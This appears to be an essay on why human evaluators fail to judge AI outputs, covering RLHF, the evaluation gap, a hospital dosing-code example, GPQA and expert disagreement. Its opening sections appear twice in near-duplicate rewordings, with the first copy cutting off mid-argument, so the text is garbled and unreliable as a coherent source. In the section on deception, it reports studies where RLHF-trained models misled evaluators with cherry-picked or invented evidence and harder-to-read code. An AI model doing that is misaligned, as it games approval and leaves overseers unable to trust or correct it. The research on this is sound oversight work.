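# Why human evaluators fall behind the AI outputs they judge

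## What an evaluator has to judge, and five ways the judgement can fail

In human evaluation of AI, people called evaluators judge the outputs of AI systems. An output can be an answer, a proof, a report, a change to a computer program, or a series of actions such as booking a trip. The companies that build these systems collect such judgements to train them, and anyone who works with an AI system makes the same kind of judgement when deciding whether to rely on its work. Since at least 2016, AI safety researchers have worried that evaluators will not keep up as the systems improve. The worry is now practical because a single output can run to thousands of lines on a subject the evaluator never studied. People misjudge such outputs for several reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing about another.

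### How human verdicts train an AI system

The best-known way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A person can't give every reward either, because the training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead asked people about a small sample and trained a second model to predict what people would have said about the rest.

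In their experiments an agent played a video game or moved a simulated robot. Contractors watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. The second model, called the reward model, gave each clip a number, and the researchers adjusted it until its numbers predicted the contractors' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

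P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

so equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of one point for A means about a 73% chance that a person picks A. Meanwhile reinforcement learning pushed the agent towards behaviour with high numbers, new clips went to the contractors, and the cycle repeated. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, to allow for slips. Random slips average out over many comparisons, but an error that most evaluators make in the same direction looks exactly like a preference in the data, and the reward model learns it as one.

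In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the loop to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. The last stage of training used 31,000 prompts, and the reward model alone scored the answers. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

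The training signal, meaning the ratings or rewards a system learns from, no longer comes only from human ratings. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two newer sources. Where a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems, the program gives the reward. Elsewhere, another AI system can rate an output for less than a cent, while one human preference costs a dollar or more. Lambert still thinks it is clear that these cheaper ratings have not replaced human data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cheap AI judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. Where the work can't be checked automatically, a person usually still has to assess how well the AI judge performs.

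### Wrong verdicts and the evaluation gap

A wrong verdict in training changes the system. If evaluators tend to mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the reward model will score confident answers higher, and training will make the system sound more confident, including in later outputs that no evaluator has rated.

A wrong verdict in use lets one bad output through, and the damage depends on where that output goes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also found that leading open-source AI projects are receiving more code and fewer human review comments per line. Some AI-written code is used to build the next model, where a mistake in use becomes a mistake in training. A flaw in a trained model may go undetected, and removing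 it requires retraining the model.

Measuring how far off a verdict is requires something to compare it with. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores for the same output. The oracle reward represents what the developer really wants. It typically comes from experts, often several together, working without a time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. The human reward is what developers collect in practice, usually from individuals working under time pressure. The training reward is a cheap automatic imitation of the human reward. Wen and colleagues found that optimising a model against this imitation increased approval of its outputs but barely increased how often they were correct.

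The evaluation gap is the distance between the oracle reward and the human reward, or more exactly the difference between an evaluator's verdict and the one that fully informed experts with unlimited time would give. Wen and colleagues needed a slightly weaker standard than "fully informed" because their evaluators judged answers about a passage and programs they could run, so everything relevant was on the screen. For many other outputs, evaluators don't have all the relevant information. They can reject good work as well as accept bad work, but training rewards the model when they accept bad work. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept, is therefore of particular interest.

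Experts can be wrong too. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) treats the verdict of good-faith experts as an upper bound on the quality of supervision people can give. If a system surpasses the best experts, the measured gap may be small even when the output is wrong.

Research on closing the gap is called scalable oversight. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used the term for the problem of getting a system to behave safely when its designers can consult the true objective only occasionally, because doing so takes a lot of resources. Bowman and colleagues define it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

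The definitions differ in what they say the evaluator lacks. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants a result that would please someone who spent a few hours inspecting it, but training has time only for a check such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by sweeping the mess under a rug. The owner can recognize a clean office and lacks only the time to inspect it. Bowman and colleagues' definition includes cases where the evaluator couldn't judge the result however long she looked. *AI Alignment*, a survey from 2023, lists both problems, as the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what the systems do. These categories describe the problem fairly but are too coarse for choosing a remedy, because "complex" may mean that the evaluator never studied the subject or that she lost track halfway through.

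### One code change, misjudged in five ways

Suppose a hospital uses software to calculate drug doses from a patient's weight, age and kidney function. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work on its own) has written a 3,000-line change to the software, and one of the hospital's engineers has to approve it or send it back. The change would cause some patients to get the wrong dose, but she approves it. Her judgement could have failed in five different ways.

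The engineer may lack the subject knowledge. For some antibiotics, pharmacologists calculate a very obese patient's dose from less than the full body weight, because the drug spreads poorly into fat and using the full weight gives too high a dose. The new code uses the full weight. The engineer understands what that line computes but doesn't see the error, which a pharmacologist would notice within seconds.

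The reasoning may be too long or too tangled to follow. Suppose each function is correct by itself, and the dose comes out wrong only because of how a dozen steps interact, including rounding in one file, a unit conversion in another and the use of a stored value in a third. The pharmacologist can't help, because no single step contains a pharmacological mistake. Another week may not help either, if the engineer can keep track of only six steps at once and the fault involves twelve. She needs a way to check long reasoning, such as a tool that follows one patient's dose through every step and shows where it goes wrong.

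She may have had too little time. The code compares kidney function with a threshold, but the comparison is reversed. She knows what the threshold is for and would have found the error and reached the right verdict in an afternoon, but the hospital gave her twenty minutes.

There may be too much to read. Of the 3,000 lines, 2,900 rename variables and add routine tests. The reversed comparison is among the other hundred, somewhere past line 2,000. She has all day, but by line 2,000 she is skimming. If the agent had sent her only the hundred lines that matter, she would have caught the error.

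The evaluator may also be unable to see the effects of the code. The code does what its specification requires, and even a pharmacologist with a month to spare and a perfect tracing tool would approve it. But the new version shows a warning so often that the nurses start clicking it away, and eventually they click away one that mattered. The 3,000 lines of code don't show what happens on the ward, so the evaluator would have changed her mind only if she had seen the effects on patients.

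In each story, one change would have corrected the verdict with everything else left the same. We can identify the source of a failure by asking what that change is. This counterfactual test classifies individual verdicts rather than evaluators, because the same engineer can misjudge one output because they don't know enough pharmacology and another because they don't have enough time.

The borders between these failures are blurry in places. Given a free month, the engineer could read up on antibiotics, so more hours would arguably fix her ignorance too. The test only makes sense for changes of a size that somebody might actually make, so an extra afternoon counts as more hours and an extra degree doesn't. Time and volume are harder to separate, since twenty minutes for 3,000 lines is both too few minutes and too many lines. The difference is whether she would use the extra hours, because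 someone who has stopped taking in what she reads gains little from them.

A wrong verdict can also have two causes at once, and testing the remedies one at a time can then make both look useless. Suppose the engineer knows no pharmacology and has only twenty minutes. A pharmacologist who joins her for those twenty minutes may never reach the bad line. With extra hours but no pharmacologist, she would reach the line and think it was fine.

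### An earlier list, and the place of deception

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a problem with RLHF tractable if better practice could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Four of the problems they list concern the difficulty of good oversight.

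| Difficulty | Label given by Casper and colleagues | Their reason | Counterpart among the five sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks reduce such mistakes, though never to zero | Too little time; too much to read |
| Partial observability (the evaluator sees only part of the situation) | Tractable | Developers can show evaluators everything the system observed | Effects out of sight |
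| Tasks too difficult to evaluate | Fundamental | Human intelligence and cognitive capacity have limits | Missing subject knowledge; reasoning too long to follow |
| Being misled | Fundamental | Human fallibility is permanent, above all against a system under optimisation pressure | Any of the five |

They say the line between the labels is not sharp, and the dosing example shows some places where it blurs. "Too difficult" covers the engineer who needs a pharmacologist, whom a company using RLHF can hire. It also covers outputs that no living expert could judge, and only this second case fits the reason they give. But one finding they cite supports keeping difficulty separate from time, because evaluators with unlimited time to check AI-written summaries still missed over half of the critical errors.

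Limited time looks less tractable when we consider cost. Casper and colleagues separately list the trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback as fundamental. More time can fix any one hurried judgement, but there may not be enough money to fix them all.

Their optimism about partial observability seems to me the weakest of the four judgements, at least for software that acts in the world.

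## What an evaluator has to judge, and five ways the judgement can fail

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what AI systems produce. The companies that build these systems collect such judgements to train them, and users make the same kind of judgement when deciding whether to rely on a system's work. The evaluator is the person who judges, and an output is whatever the system produces for judgement, such as an answer, a proof, a report, a change to a computer program, or a series of actions like booking a trip. Since at least 2016, AI safety researchers have worried that evaluators will not keep up as the systems improve. This worry is now practical because a single output can run to thousands of lines on a subject the evaluator never studied. People misjudge such outputs for several reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing about another.

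### How human verdicts train an AI system

The best-known way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for each attempt at a task and learns to favour whatever was rewarded more. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A person can't assign every reward either, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead asked people to judge a small sample of the system's behaviour and trained a second model to predict how people would judge the rest.

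In their experiments an agent played a video game or moved a simulated robot. Contractors watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. The second model, the reward model, gave each clip a number, and the researchers adjusted it until its numbers predicted the contractors' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

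P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

so equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of one point for A means about a 73% chance that a person picks A. Meanwhile reinforcement learning pushed the agent towards behaviour with high numbers, new clips went to the contractors, and the cycle repeated. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but when most evaluators err in the same direction, the reward model learns the error as a preference, because the two look the same in the data.

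Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the loop to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. The last stage of training used 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored all the answers without human rankings. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

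AI systems no longer learn only from human ratings. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two newer sources of ratings or rewards. Where a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems, the program gives the reward. Elsewhere, another AI system can do the rating for less than a cent, while one human preference costs a dollar or more. In Lambert's view, these cheaper ratings have clearly not replaced human data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cheap AI judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. Someone has to check how well such a judge performs, and for work with no automatic check, a person usually still does this.

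### Wrong verdicts and the evaluation gap

A wrong verdict in training changes the system itself. If evaluators tend to mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, and training makes the system sound more confident, including in later outputs that no evaluator has rated.

A wrong verdict in use lets one bad output through, and the damage depends on where that output goes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own estimates. It also reports that leading open-source AI projects are receiving more code and fewer human review comments per line. Some AI-written code is used to build the next model, where a mistake in use becomes a mistake in training. A flaw that reaches a trained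 model may escape detection, and removing it means training the model again.

Measuring how far off a verdict is requires something to compare it with. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three scores for the same output. The oracle reward represents what the developer really wants. It typically comes from experts, often several together, who work without a time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. The human reward is what developers collect in practice, usually from individuals working under time pressure. The reward in training is a cheap automatic imitation of the human reward. Wen and colleagues found that optimising a model against this imitation won it more approval but barely made it correct more often.

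The evaluation gap is the difference between the human reward, which reflects an evaluator's verdict, and the oracle reward, which reflects the verdict that fully informed experts with unlimited time would give. "Fully informed" is a slightly stronger condition than Wen and colleagues needed, because their evaluators judged answers about a passage and programs they could run, with everything relevant on the screen. Many other outputs can't be judged from what is on the screen alone. Evaluators can reject good work or accept bad work, but training rewards the model when they accept bad work. This is why the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right, is of interest.

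Experts can be wrong too. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) treats the verdict of good-faith experts as an upper bound on the quality of supervision people can give. If a system surpasses the best experts, the measured gap between evaluators and experts may be small even when the output is wrong.

Research on closing the gap is called scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term for the problem of making a system behave safely when its designers can check its behaviour against the true objective only occasionally, because each check takes a lot of resources. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

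The definitions differ in what the evaluator lacks. Amodei and colleagues illustrate theirs with a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants a result that would please someone who spent a few hours inspecting it, but training has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by sweeping the mess under a rug. The owner can recognise a clean office but lacks the time to inspect it thoroughly. Bowman and colleagues' definition also covers cases where the inspector couldn't tell however long she looked. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists both problems, as the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what the systems do. That description is fair but too coarse for choosing a remedy, because "complex" may mean that the evaluator never studied the subject or that she lost track halfway through.

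### One code change, misjudged in five ways

Suppose a hospital uses software to calculate drug doses from a patient's weight, age and kidney function. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work on its own) has written a 3,000-line change to that software, and a hospital engineer has to approve the change or send it back. The change would give some patients the wrong dose, but she approves it. This could happen in five quite different ways.

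The engineer may lack the subject knowledge. For some antibiotics, pharmacologists count only part of a very obese patient's weight, because the drug spreads poorly into fat and a dose based on the full weight would be too high. The new code uses the full weight. The engineer understands what that line computes but doesn't see the error, which a pharmacologist would quickly notice.

The reasoning may be too long or too tangled to follow. Suppose each function is correct by itself, and the dose comes out wrong only because of how a dozen steps interact, including a rounding step in one file, a unit conversion in another and a stored value in a third. The pharmacologist can't help, since no single step contains a pharmacological mistake. Another week may not help either, if the engineer can keep track of six steps at once and the fault involves twelve. She needs a way to check long reasoning,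 such as a tool that follows one patient's dose through every step and shows where it goes wrong.

The evaluator may have had too little time. Suppose the code compares kidney function with a threshold but reverses the comparison. She knows what the threshold is for and would have found the error in an afternoon, but the hospital gave her twenty minutes.

There may be too much to read. Of the 3,000 lines, 2,900 rename variables and add routine tests. The reversed comparison is in the other hundred, somewhere past line 2,000. She has all day to review the change, but by line 2,000 she is skimming. If the agent had sent her only the hundred lines that matter, she would have caught the error.

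The evaluator may also be unable to see the effects of the code she approves. The code meets its specification, and even a pharmacologist with a month to review it and a perfect tracing tool would have approved it. But the new version shows a warning so often that the nurses start clicking it away, and eventually they click away one that mattered. The 3,000 lines of code contain no record of what happens on the ward, so only seeing the effects on patients would have changed her mind.

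In each story, one change would have corrected the verdict with everything else left the same. We can identify the source of the failure by asking what that change is. We call this the counterfactual test. It applies to single verdicts, because the same engineer can get one wrong for lack of pharmacology knowledge and another for lack of time.

The five failures overlap in places. Given a free month, the engineer could read up on antibiotics, so more time could also fix her lack of knowledge. The test therefore only makes sense for changes somebody might actually make, such as giving her an extra afternoon but not a second degree. Time and volume are harder to separate, since twenty minutes for 3,000 lines is both too little time and too many lines. The difference is whether she would use the extra hours, because someone who has stopped taking in what she reads gains little from them.

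A wrong verdict can have two causes at once, and fixing only one may not correct it. Suppose the engineer knows no pharmacology and has only twenty minutes. If a pharmacologist joins her for those twenty minutes, they may never reach the bad line. With extra hours but no pharmacologist, she would reach the line but it would seem fine to her. A test of each remedy separately would therefore make both look useless, even if they would work together.

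### An earlier list, and the place of deception

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF to overcome. Four of the problems it lists concern the difficulty of good oversight.

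| Difficulty | Label | Reason for the label | Counterpart among the five sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks reduce such mistakes, though never to zero | Too little time; too much to read |
| Partial observability (the evaluator sees only part of the situation) | Tractable | Developers can show evaluators everything the system observed | Effects out of sight |
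| Tasks too difficult to evaluate | Fundamental | Human intelligence and cognitive capacity have limits | Missing subject knowledge; reasoning too long to follow |
| Being misled | Fundamental | People stay fallible, above all against a system under optimisation pressure | Any of the five |

Casper and colleagues describe the line between the labels as soft, and the dosing example shows some cases where it is unclear. "Too difficult" covers the engineer who needs a pharmacologist, and a company using RLHF can hire pharmacologists. It also covers outputs that no living expert can judge, and the reason in the table fits only those. Still, Casper and colleagues cite a finding that supports keeping difficulty separate from lack of time. Evaluators with unlimited time to check AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

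Limited time looks harder to fix once cost is considered. In a separate entry, Casper and colleagues list the trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback as fundamental. Any one hurried judgement can be corrected with more time, but there may not be enough money to correct them all.

Their optimism seems least secure on partial observability. Showing the engineer everything the agent observed would not help in the hospital case, because the agent never observed the ward either. The remedy works for facts that the system had and the evaluator lacked, but somebody has to go and check for effects that neither of them saw.

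Casper and colleagues list being misled as a separate problem, which is reasonable because they are cataloguing what RLHF does, and RLHF rewards whatever evaluators approve. It isn't a separate category under the counterfactual test, because a misleading output exploits something the evaluator can't do or can't see. Wen and colleagues surveyed their evaluators and found that trained models had defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, which works on a reader who has no time to search the passage. The models had also written less readable programs, which works on a reader who is already struggling to follow the code. With enough time or a tracing tool, these readers would no longer be misled, even though the system hadn't changed.

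Leaving deception off the list has a drawback, because optimisation changes which errors reach the evaluator. A careless programmer makes all kinds of mistakes, including ones the engineer would notice. Training a model to win her approval removes the mistakes she notices and leaves the rest. Wen and colleagues saw something like this in their programming task, where the trained model made fewer of the common errors that people check for. The same weakness in an evaluator therefore lets through more bad work after training than before, and a study that tests evaluators only on unoptimised outputs will probably overestimate how well they judge.

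Flattery in the everyday sense doesn't fit this scheme well. An evaluator with unlimited knowledge and time may still approve an output because it agrees with her, and none of the five changes would help. Casper and colleagues put evaluators' biases in a separate category, with people who pursue the wrong goals. The five sources likewise apply only to an evaluator who is honestly trying to get the verdict right.

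## When the evaluator lacks the subject knowledge

The hospital engineer who approved the wrong antibiotic dose couldn't tell that the faulty line rested on a false premise, because nothing in the program marked it as false. She still had to give a verdict, so she relied on what she could judge, such as whether the explanation was clear and sounded confident. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI answer about a medical condition. A novice might judge it by its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it got the urgency right and whether its confidence fits the evidence.

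An evaluator who lacks subject knowledge can rely on cues such as a confident tone, and these can be useful for a while. Suppose 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones sound confident, and she approves whatever sounds confident. She then approves 30% of wrong outputs, which is poor but far better than guessing. Now a developer trains the system on her verdicts until 90% of wrong outputs sound confident too. She approves wrong outputs as often as correct ones, so her approval no longer helps distinguish them. Without subject knowledge, she has no way of noticing that her rule has stopped working.

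### What half an hour of searching is worth

GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, gives some idea of how far evaluators can make up for missing subject knowledge by looking things up. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-way multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. Other specialists, who had or were working towards a PhD in the field, then tried the questions, and so did skilled people from outside it. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The outsiders got 34%, although they could use the whole web and spent over 30 minutes on the average question. Rein and colleagues offered them large bonuses for correct answers, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

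Blind guessing scores 25% on such a test. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, and k is the share they know, their accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

On that simple assumption, the outsiders knew only 12% of the answers even after their half hour of searching, while the specialists knew 53%. Rein and colleagues did not test a group with less time, so their results don't show how much the searching helped.

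GPQA probably makes the outsiders' position look worse than an evaluator's usually is. They had to produce an answer, whereas an evaluator gets one from the system, perhaps with an argument she can check. GPQA also uses questions chosen because searching fails on them. The engineer could easily look up her question about antibiotics if she suspected the line, but she has no reason to suspect it. Still, when the answer does depend on years of study, an extra half hour can't replace them.

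### When the model is more reliable than the answer key

GPQA is no longer useful as a test of AI systems. Its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, consists of 198 questions on which the specialists agreed with the answer key and most outsiders got the answer wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 96.0%, its best result at any effort setting. By then, Vals AI's independent leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond*, listed several other models at around 95%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases.

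The 96% is not comparable with the specialists' 74%, because the Diamond set leaves out the questions on which specialists disagreed with the answer key. But a score that high makes a specialist's label weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model that errs independently of the key is right 60% of the time. When the two disagree, the key is at fault in only about 7% of cases, leaving aside questions that both get wrong. If the model is right 98% of the time, the key is at fault in about 72% of the disagreements. With the same key, a disagreement is usually the weaker model's mistake but usually the expert's mistake when the model is stronger.

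In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers re-examine six physics benchmarks in their own subfields. Most of the apparent model errors they examined came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading software. In a benchmark on condensed matter theory written by specialists, the reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one, and the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On the physics questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, also written by experts, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the reviewers cut the set from 202 questions to 116.

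The second of these gains probably overstates the correction. To save work on that test, the reviewers examined only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so they would have missed any question where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. The condensed matter result is less affected by this weakness, and repairs to 29 of 50 questions are hard to dismiss.

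But experts did find these faults. The physicists could settle a disagreement once a strong model's answer had shown them where to look. An expert's first answer is therefore a less reliable label than it used to be, while an expert's considered review is still valuable but costs more. Label errors also affect measurements of non-experts, because someone who accepts a correct answer from the model is counted as fooled when the answer key is wrong.

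### Crowd workers, experts and matters of judgement

The need for expertise is less obvious when rating a reply to a friend in distress than when grading a physics answer, and a company might reasonably think that any considerate person can rate the reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) tested this assumption on 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) and three language models answered the same questions about each conversation, such as how much the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

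In one set of 50 conversations, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the replies that the experts judged dismissive. Two experts never split this way. One supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different", which the experts found dismissive because it turns one person's trouble into something everybody has. Of the four crowd workers whose readings Kumar and colleagues describe, only one agreed, and another thought the reply validated the person's emotions.

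The crowd workers also erred in a consistent direction, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that they gave supporters credit for good intentions. Averaging doesn't remove errors that lean the same way, and the average crowd rating was still further from the experts' ratings than the experts were from one another. The workers on one set of conversations had received an hour of training, but that didn't close the gap either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the median agreement was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between crowd and experts (the discussion section gives 0.20, but the paper's table of individual values yields 0.33).

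There is a serious objection to treating the experts as right here. In some conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies, and on six of the nine questions with such ratings, the crowd came closer to them than the experts did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues reply that politeness may have inflated both the recipients' and the crowd's ratings, which would make the crowd look more perceptive than it was. I think the objection still has some force. If a reply is good because it meets the standards of communication research, the crowd lacked knowledge that the experts had. But if it is good because the recipient felt understood, both groups were guessing at something only the recipient could report.

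Experts also often disagree with each other about which of two AI answers is better, the usual form of preference data. MultiPref contains 10,461 such comparisons between six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a reanalysis of MultiPref, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Part of that disagreement must come from pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. To avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, Jha then looked only at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. Even there, the experts and the crowd gave different verdicts on 23.6% of items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

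Yet the six models came out in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. Over thousands of comparisons, the differences between the groups largely cancelled out, and most of the models were far enough apart that the remaining differences did not change their order. Jha warns that with the same amount of disagreement, a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing in at least one place. A reward model also learns from individual comparisons, so a wrong winner in one of them goes into training even if the overall ranking is correct. Jha did not measure the effect on reward models and presents this last point as a conjecture.

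All three AI judges he tested agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, so they may not supply the missing expertise. He suggests, but could not check, that this is because the developers trained the models on crowd workers' preferences. His single-author preprint covers three models from two companies, so the size of the gap may differ for other judges.

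Kumar and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Their language models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. This may be because the models answered specific questions about a conversation, with worked examples in the prompt, while Jha's gave an overall preference between two answers. If so, part of the expertise came from the questions.

### Getting the knowledge from the system under judgement

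An evaluator who doesn't know the subject could also question the AI system itself. Bowman and colleagues tried this using sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts check the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys for this check instead of experts.

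The participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. Another worked on QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. This group had five minutes per question, although reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes. For comparison, a separate set of 100 questions was answered without the model.

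| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Only the MMLU results are relevant to evaluators who lack subject knowledge. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer the QuALITY questions after reading the story, so those participants lacked time, not knowledge. They could also check the model's answer by asking for a quotation and finding it in the story, whereas someone who doesn't know pharmacology has no such text to check.

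On MMLU, participants working with the model scored about ten points higher than the better of the two did alone. Participants said they had learned to trust the model on facts and distrust it on long reasoning and arithmetic. Some asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question and restarted the chat between questions to expose inconsistencies. Bowman and colleagues cautioned that participants sometimes accepted confident false claims because they had little way to check them. The researchers had also shown participants the right answer after each question, which someone evaluating a truly superior system could not expect. They had dropped one participant per task who did far better than the others without the model, because the design needs people who lack what the model can supply.

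Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found reason to doubt that cross-examination had produced the gain on MMLU. If it had, one might expect longer conversations to end in better answers, but participants who answered correctly had taken 4.5 turns on average and those who answered wrongly 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants hadn't consulted the model at all, and people who restarted the chat at least once did worse. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model.

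The transcripts can't prove this. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and also to more wrong answers, so the pattern would appear even if questioning the model helped. But a rough calculation shows that deference could have been enough. By the formula for GPQA, participants who score 57.2% alone know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they answer those themselves and take the model's word on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time:

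0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The estimate overstates the benefit of deference if, as is likely, questions that stump people are also harder for the model. Participants may also have got better answers from the model than it would give to a plain question. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, nearly five points below the actual score, which fits Recchia and colleagues' view that deference was less useful there.

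Deference raises accuracy, so it can look like successful oversight, but the deferring evaluator accepts every wrong answer the model gives on the 57% of questions she can't answer, however good the model becomes. As the model improves, its remaining mistakes will tend to fall on questions she doesn't know, so she will catch a smaller share of them. Her labels on those questions are also useless for training, because they repeat the model's answers. A method of oversight therefore has to beat deference, not just the unaided person. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple methods they tried in their own experiments, though they leave open whether stronger ones would do better, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

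### Hiring experts and writing their judgement down

The direct remedy is to have someone who knows the subject judge the outputs. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) shows how long this takes when the outputs are long. Its 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on and graded the answers of six AI models. A specialist needed about five hours to grade the six answers to one question, and two specialists graded each set, so the grading took more than 4,000 hours. At five hours per prompt, with one expert for each, the 33,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' study would take 165,000 hours, or some 80 years of full-time work.

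Paying for specialists buys better-informed verdicts, but specialists still disagree. When two of them ranked the same six answers, their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34. Ignoring ties, this means they put about two pairs of answers out of three in the same order, compared with one in two by chance. Experts on European business may have less to agree about than pharmacologists. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein's 2009 conclusion that expert intuition is reliable only where the subject has regularities to learn and the expert has practised for a long time with feedback. Long-range political prediction doesn't meet those conditions, and experts do badly at it, so hiring one would add little.

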